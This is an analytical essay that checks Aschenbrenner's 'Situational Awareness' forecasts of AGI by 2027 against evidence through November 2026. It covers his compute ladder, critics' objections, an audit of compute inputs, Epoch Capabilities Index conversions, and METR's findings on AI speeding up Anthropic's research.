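Growing effective compute by 5 OOMs between GPT-4 and the end of 2027 would lead to AGI only if ability kept rising with it. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* restates Aschenbrenner's argument as two separate expectations, that another five OOMs can arrive by 2027 and that they will bring a comparable increase in what AI can do.

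### The school-age ladder

Aschenbrenner measures ability by school age. The last column of this table splits his estimate of the first jump, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, into two steps. All the algorithmic gains are in the second step, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, because GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2.

| Model | Label | Examples he gives | Effective compute gained since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
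| GPT-2 (2019) | Preschooler | A semi-coherent story about unicorns; trouble counting to five | – |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Elementary schooler | Basic arithmetic, corrected grammar, simple marketing copy | About 2 OOMs |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Smart high schooler | Complex code; better exam scores than most students | 2.5–4 OOMs |
| A model of 2027 | AI researcher or engineer | – | 3–6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |

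To get from this ladder to AGI, Aschenbrenner must assume that equal numbers of OOMs bring equal gains in ability, that the school labels mark steps on a single scale, and that AGI lies no more than one such jump above GPT-4.

His evidence for equal gains includes OpenAI's graph of GPT-4's coding ability, which uses the mean log pass rate, the average logarithm of the model's chance of solving each problem. On this measure, going from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as going from 10% to 100%, but only the second change gives a programmer a model to rely on. Progress can look smooth and predictable on a suitable measure even though the steps may differ greatly in practical value.

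The labels are even looser. Aschenbrenner chose them by asking what impressed people about each model, so they describe a model's best work more than its typical work. He himself calls the unicorn story "very-cherry-picked." He also suggests that AI is developing at about three times the pace of a child. The labels fit this, since going from a preschooler of 4 to a high schooler of 17 is 13 years of growth in four. Another four years at that pace would take the high schooler to about 29, when many researchers have recently finished a doctorate.

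A person's development from age 17 to 29 doesn't repeat the growth from 4 to 17. One critic of the essay notes that people with doctorates are often no more intelligent than they were in high school and have mainly gained knowledge. This could support Aschenbrenner's argument, because models pick up knowledge easily, or weaken it, because much of a doctorate is practice at long projects, where the models of 2024 were weakest.

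Aschenbrenner says only that another jump of that size "very well could" be enough to reach AGI, and the data don't establish that AGI is one jump away. His claim depends heavily on GPT-4 already being at high-school level. If he placed GPT-4 too high, the same increase in effective compute would lead to a lower level of ability.

His best argument for extrapolating anyway is that people who bet against deep learning have often lost. When researchers released the MATH benchmark in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of its problems, and its creators doubted that scaling alone would be a practical way to do well on it. Within about a year the best score was 50%, far above what professional forecasters had expected. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on his midterm exam by 2029, and GPT-4 got one within months. These cases are good reasons to expect fast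 progress, but they are weaker evidence for forecasting by counting compute, because Minerva, the Google model that reached 50% on MATH, relied on majority voting and extra training as well as scale.

### Objections to the starting point

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, published by Lawfare two months after the essay, argued that GPT-4 was not equivalent to a smart high schooler. High schoolers could drive, multiply long numbers and handle customers at a car dealership, which models could not do reliably. Models could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter but might invent court cases for a legal brief. He argued that placing them on one axis hides the weaknesses that matter most for replacing workers.

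The "smart high schooler" label is hard to refute, because Aschenbrenner attributes most of GPT-4's failures to hobbling. A critic of the essay also argued that if GPT-4 is that capable and an AI researcher's job is "fairly straightforward", as Aschenbrenner claims, a company could already get research done by running ten thousand copies. The obvious reply is that many people who can't do a job don't add up to one who can. This reply resolves the contradiction, but it means the copies are useful for research only once each one reaches a researcher's level, and the ladder is supposed to show that they will.

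Kannegieter also doubted that language models could reason. He cited the puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), on which the best model scored 43% in July 2024 and people averaged 84%. By November 2026, the best score on the original ARC benchmark had reached 98.5%, according to the data website Globaia. He also expected a shortage of good data to slow progress, but the best models have improved faster since he wrote.

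Kannegieter was partly right about how the problems would be solved. He said that solving them would take new tools as well as scale, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model about six weeks later. Aschenbrenner had expected that change, so it counts against Kannegieter's timeline more than against his view of what was needed.

Kannegieter's point about AlphaGo has held up best. Aschenbrenner used the program to suggest that models could become superhuman through practice, but Go, unlike most work, always ends in a clear win or loss. In 2026, METR found the same divide between tasks that can be checked and work that takes judgment.

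Kannegieter also raises a concern about made-up answers, noting that Aschenbrenner uses the word "hallucination" only once in 165 pages. The concern remains relevant because an AI researcher that builds on its own errors would soon produce useless work. Longer tasks make the problem worse, since each step gives the model another chance to make an error.

### An audit of the inputs

In June 2025, an independent audit compared the essay series with public data and concluded that its estimates mostly checked out. The audit leaves open whether ability followed, and covers the growth of the inputs and of the industry behind them:

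| Quantity | Expected by mid-2025 | Audit's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.5 OOMs a year above GPT-4 | Grok 3 about a third of an OOM above the trend; recent OpenAI and Anthropic models a third to a half below |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.5 OOMs a year | 0.4–0.8 OOMs a year |
| Unhobbling | 0.5 OOMs a year, as the audit reads the essay | 0.56 OOMs a year, plausibly 0.2–0.9 |
| Largest training cluster | 300,000 H100s | 100,000–150,000 |
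| World investment in AI | About $300 billion a year | About $320 billion at four companies, partly for other purposes |
| AI chips shipped in 2025 | 15–20 million | 12–16 million |
| AI's share of advanced production at the chipmaker TSMC | Mid-teens, in percent | 6–7% |
| AI's share of US electricity | About 3% | 2.3–2.9% |
| Largest AI revenue of one company, early 2025 | $10 billion a year | $13 billion (Microsoft) |

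Some of these results are less favorable than the audit's conclusion suggests. AI's share of TSMC's advanced production was less than half the expected figure, yet the audit lists it as a checkpoint the industry had met. Most of the range for chip shipments is also below the forecast. The electricity estimate includes power plants that companies had contracted or were still building, so it does not measure how much electricity AI was using in 2025.

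The audit's rate for algorithmic efficiency contains a dating error. The audit multiplies gains from better optimizers (the rules that adjust a model's parameters), mixture of experts and cleaner data to get 3.5x to 10x since GPT-4, then spreads them over 15 months, although GPT-4 had come out 27 months earlier. Over 27 months, the same gains come to 0.24 to 0.44 OOMs a year, which is below Aschenbrenner's rate. Multiplying gains from separate papers can also count overlapping gains twice, and one reader of the audit objected that few optimizers with such large claimed savings are used in big training runs.

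The unhobbling estimate is the weakest. The auditor gathered papers from June 2024 to May 2025 and judged that new training techniques typically gave 2x to 5x, and tools and scaffolds another 1x to 3x. Multiplied together, these give 2x to 15x, or 0.3 to 1.2 OOMs, which is too wide a range to justify the second decimal place in 0.56.

Many of the underlying gains aren't multiples of compute either. The audit counts the rise in DeepSeek R1-Zero's score on the AIME math exam, from 15.6% to 71.0%, as a 4.5x jump, but this is a ratio of scores, and the compute-equivalent gain could be far more or far less. The auditor calls the conversion heuristic and unrigorous. Aschenbrenner never gave a rate for unhobbling, so the close match between 0.56 and 0.5 doesn't confirm anything he forecast.

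The audit supports the forecast for investment and, more loosely, for compute. Its figures for algorithms and unhobbling add little to the direct measurements of efficiency discussed earlier.

### Ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The best available measure of overall ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI introduced it in October 2025 because models kept reaching the ceilings of single benchmarks. The index estimates one score per model from at least four benchmark results, using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch recalculates the whole index when it adds models, which can move older scores by a few points.

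According to Globaia, the best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The first 28 points, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, took 29 months, and the next 24 took about 15 months.

To compare this with the forecast, the points have to be converted into OOMs. The gap of 1.05 *Rosetta Stone* points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 corresponds to 28 points on the ECI. At the Llama average of 0.39 points per OOM of compute, this gives

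0.39 × 28 / 1.05 = 10.4 ECI points per OOM

The rise of 52 points since GPT-4 is then equivalent to 5.0 OOMs. The answer depends on which Llama models set the exchange rate:

| Exchange rate | ECI points per OOM | Rise since GPT-4, in OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama family that gained most from compute | 13.3 | 3.9 |
| Average of three families | 10.4 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1, which gained least | 6.1 | 8.5 |

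The middle estimate is 5 OOMs, which was Aschenbrenner's best guess for the end of 2027, more than a year later. But his figure excludes unhobbling, while the index includes the gains from reasoning and better post-training. At his rate of 1 OOM a year, effective compute would have grown by 3.7 OOMs between GPT-4's release and November 2026. Unhobbling could account for the remaining 1.3 OOMs, although the uncertainty in the exchange rate is larger than that.

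This calculation assumes that equal OOMs bring equal gains when it applies the Llama rate to much stronger models, so it can't show that they do. The index can't measure the first jump because Globaia's series starts with GPT-4. It does show that ability, at least on benchmarks, has so far risen about as much as the forecast needs.

Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. At 10.4 points per OOM, these rates equal 1.3 and 0.6 OOMs a year. The forecast implied about 1 OOM a year from growth in effective compute alone, so non-reasoning models fell short of it and reasoning models exceeded it. The rate for non-reasoning models may understate what scaling could have achieved, because developers moved their best efforts to reasoning.

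Epoch AI also notes that the best scores have risen faster since April 2024, a change that roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning, although OpenAI did not release o1 until that September. Neither result fits the simple explanation that ability rises because training runs get bigger.

GPT-4.5, which used far more compute than GPT-4 but was not a reasoning model, is the closest test of scaling alone. Its gain of 0.49 points on the *Rosetta Stone* scale corresponds to 1.3 OOMs at the Llama rate. Aschenbrenner's two trends together would have added about 1.9 OOMs in the 23 months between the two models, so GPT-4.5 achieved roughly two thirds of the expected gain.

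GPT-4.5 disappointed people partly because they expected too much from a smaller step. By Aschenbrenner's count, going from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took 2.5 to 4 OOMs of effective compute. GPT-4.5's gain was worth 1.3 OOMs, a third to a half of that. Extra compute therefore seems to have improved the model about as much as the Llama results would predict, but reasoning improved models more efficiently. GPT-5 gained more than twice as much over GPT-4 as GPT-4.5 did.

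### The essay's dated claims

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the commentator Dubach (2026) checked the wider series of essays against evidence up to May 21, 2026. He judges that most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts had come true, had gained support or were on track. His examples include the power shortage and the turn to natural gas, such as the ten gas plants Meta ordered for a planned 7.5 GW site. He finds that most of the political forecasts had failed or the opposite had happened. The leading laboratories had not merged into a government project, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and the United States had loosened its export controls on chips. He treats his verdict as provisional because some deadlines run to 2028 or later.

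Dubach calls the method "unusually well calibrated", which goes beyond his evidence. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events he gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, but Aschenbrenner gives no probabilities. Dubach also credits him with predicting reasoning models before they existed. But Aschenbrenner notes in a footnote that people were already working on models that think before they answer, and he had worked at OpenAI until shortly before he published the essay. Most of the successes on the list concern power, chips and money, so they are better evidence about the inputs than about what models can do.

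Six claims in Situational Awareness do concern ability. These are the verdicts as of November 2026:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, will fall in "the next generation or two" | Best score rose from about 60% to 94.3%; experts score about 80% | Met |
| Models will think before they answer | OpenAI released o1 three months after the essay, and reasoning models now lead | Met |
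| Models will use a computer as a person does | Best scores on four agent benchmarks rose from 1–20% in 2024 to 66–93%, but few business functions use agents | Partly met |
| Models will gain long-term memory | Models can save and reread notes, but do not learn continuously from their work | Partly met |
| An agent will work alone for weeks by the end of 2027 | Half of tasks that take a person about 17 hours, with longer measurements unreliable | Open |
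| A model will do an AI researcher's work by 2027 | AI led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, and no part was fully automated | Open |

The GPQA prediction is the clearest success. According to Dubach, GPT-5 scored 88.4% without tools and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview later reached 94.3%. Aschenbrenner's starting figure of 60% for Claude 3 Opus was generous, since it came from a majority vote among 32 attempts. But the success is weak evidence for AGI by his own standard. He wrote in a footnote that saturating every existing benchmark by 2027 would not mean much, because it is hard to make benchmarks difficult enough.

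The agent scores come from Stanford's AI Index 2026, as Globaia presents them. The four benchmarks cover web navigation, computer use, terminal commands and cybersecurity, so some of the progress is in work that programmers do through text. Aschenbrenner described a broader agent that joins video calls, messages colleagues and uses a company's software. According to the same data, deployment remains in single digits across most business functions. That may reflect slow adoption, which he expected, as well as weak agents.

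Systems can now carry information from one session to the next, which partly meets the memory requirement. They still fall short of the new employee he had in mind, who understands the company after a month. A saved note helps only if the model recorded the right thing and later finds it. Otherwise, Dwarkesh's complaint about lost lessons still applies.

None of Aschenbrenner's six predictions has failed yet, but the two that matter most for AGI aren't due until the end of 2027. For the prediction of an agent that works for weeks to come true, the time horizon METR measures would have to keep doubling at its recent pace, and the agent would also have to handle work that is harder to check than METR's tasks.

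### How much of an AI researcher's work AI can do

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on this question. In September 2026 it divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and rated how much Claude did of each, on a scale from no AI to full automation. "AI leads" means that Claude takes a high-level request and does most of the task, and a person approves the result. Globaia gives the share of work that Claude led:

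| Month in 2026 | March | April | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share led by Claude | 1% | 3% | 12% | 14% | 22% | 26% |

Anthropic used Claude to make these ratings, which matched staff ratings exactly in 59% of cases and were within one level in 97%. Two employees who rated the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time, so the exact level is partly subjective. The figures also don't distinguish between doing a large share of the work and doing the hardest part of it. A separate Epoch AI analysis, also described by Globaia, found that AI typically leads in writing code, launching training runs and reviewing code, but people still decide what to work on and how to divide the compute.

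Coding output can therefore rise more than research output. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, argues that faster coding cannot raise research output much if other work is the bottleneck. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even if AI made coding instant, the researcher could finish at most twice as many projects, however much code the AI wrote.

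Staff surveys are unreliable too. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's employee survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. In October, employees who used Anthropic's strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and described their own productivity rather than the speed of the whole company.

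METR had better evidence for its own estimate. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and published its findings on November 5. According to Globaia's summary of the main result, Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on the company's version of the ECI, and since October 2025 they have gained about 29 a year, 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). More broadly, METR judges that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, and it would not be surprised by any increase from 1.3x to 3x.

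METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of it. Aschenbrenner expected AI to accelerate AI research, which now seems to be happening. But progress on the benchmarks doubled without compute growing any faster, so counting compute would not have predicted the speedup.

The estimate has several weak points. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Including other companies' models lowers the speedup to 1.4x. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the public models alone could show a single step up at Claude Mythos with no lasting change of pace, and that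 the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Outsiders can't check those models' scores, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

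Despite the speedup, METR concluded that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though METR's researchers heard of "signs of life" of this. Anthropic's AI of late 2026 is therefore a powerful assistant to researchers but falls short of Aschenbrenner's definition of AGI.

Whether it will meet that definition by the end of 2027 depends on what caused the speedup. On November 10 the AI Futures Project put METR's finding into its own model. If the total speedup is 2x and AI causes 80% of it on a logarithmic scale, AI alone gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7x. Globaia reports that all six forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. By this they mean an AI that can do all of an AI company's coding and matches its best people in research taste, a standard at least as demanding as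 Aschenbrenner's AGI. In August, all six had put the chance of a speedup this large by now below 4%.

A larger training run or a similar one-time change could also explain the jump. If progress continues at twice its old pace, 2027 will bring about two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. The AI Futures model gives four to five years' worth if each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Globaia cites a third group, writing for the publication Scheme, who think superintelligence would arrive around 2030 rather than 2027 if AI's true contribution is only 1.2x to 1.5x. Scores from Anthropic's next models should help distinguish a one-time jump from a feedback loop, because a one-time jump would leave the yearly gain near 29 points or lower, while a feedback loop would keep raising it.
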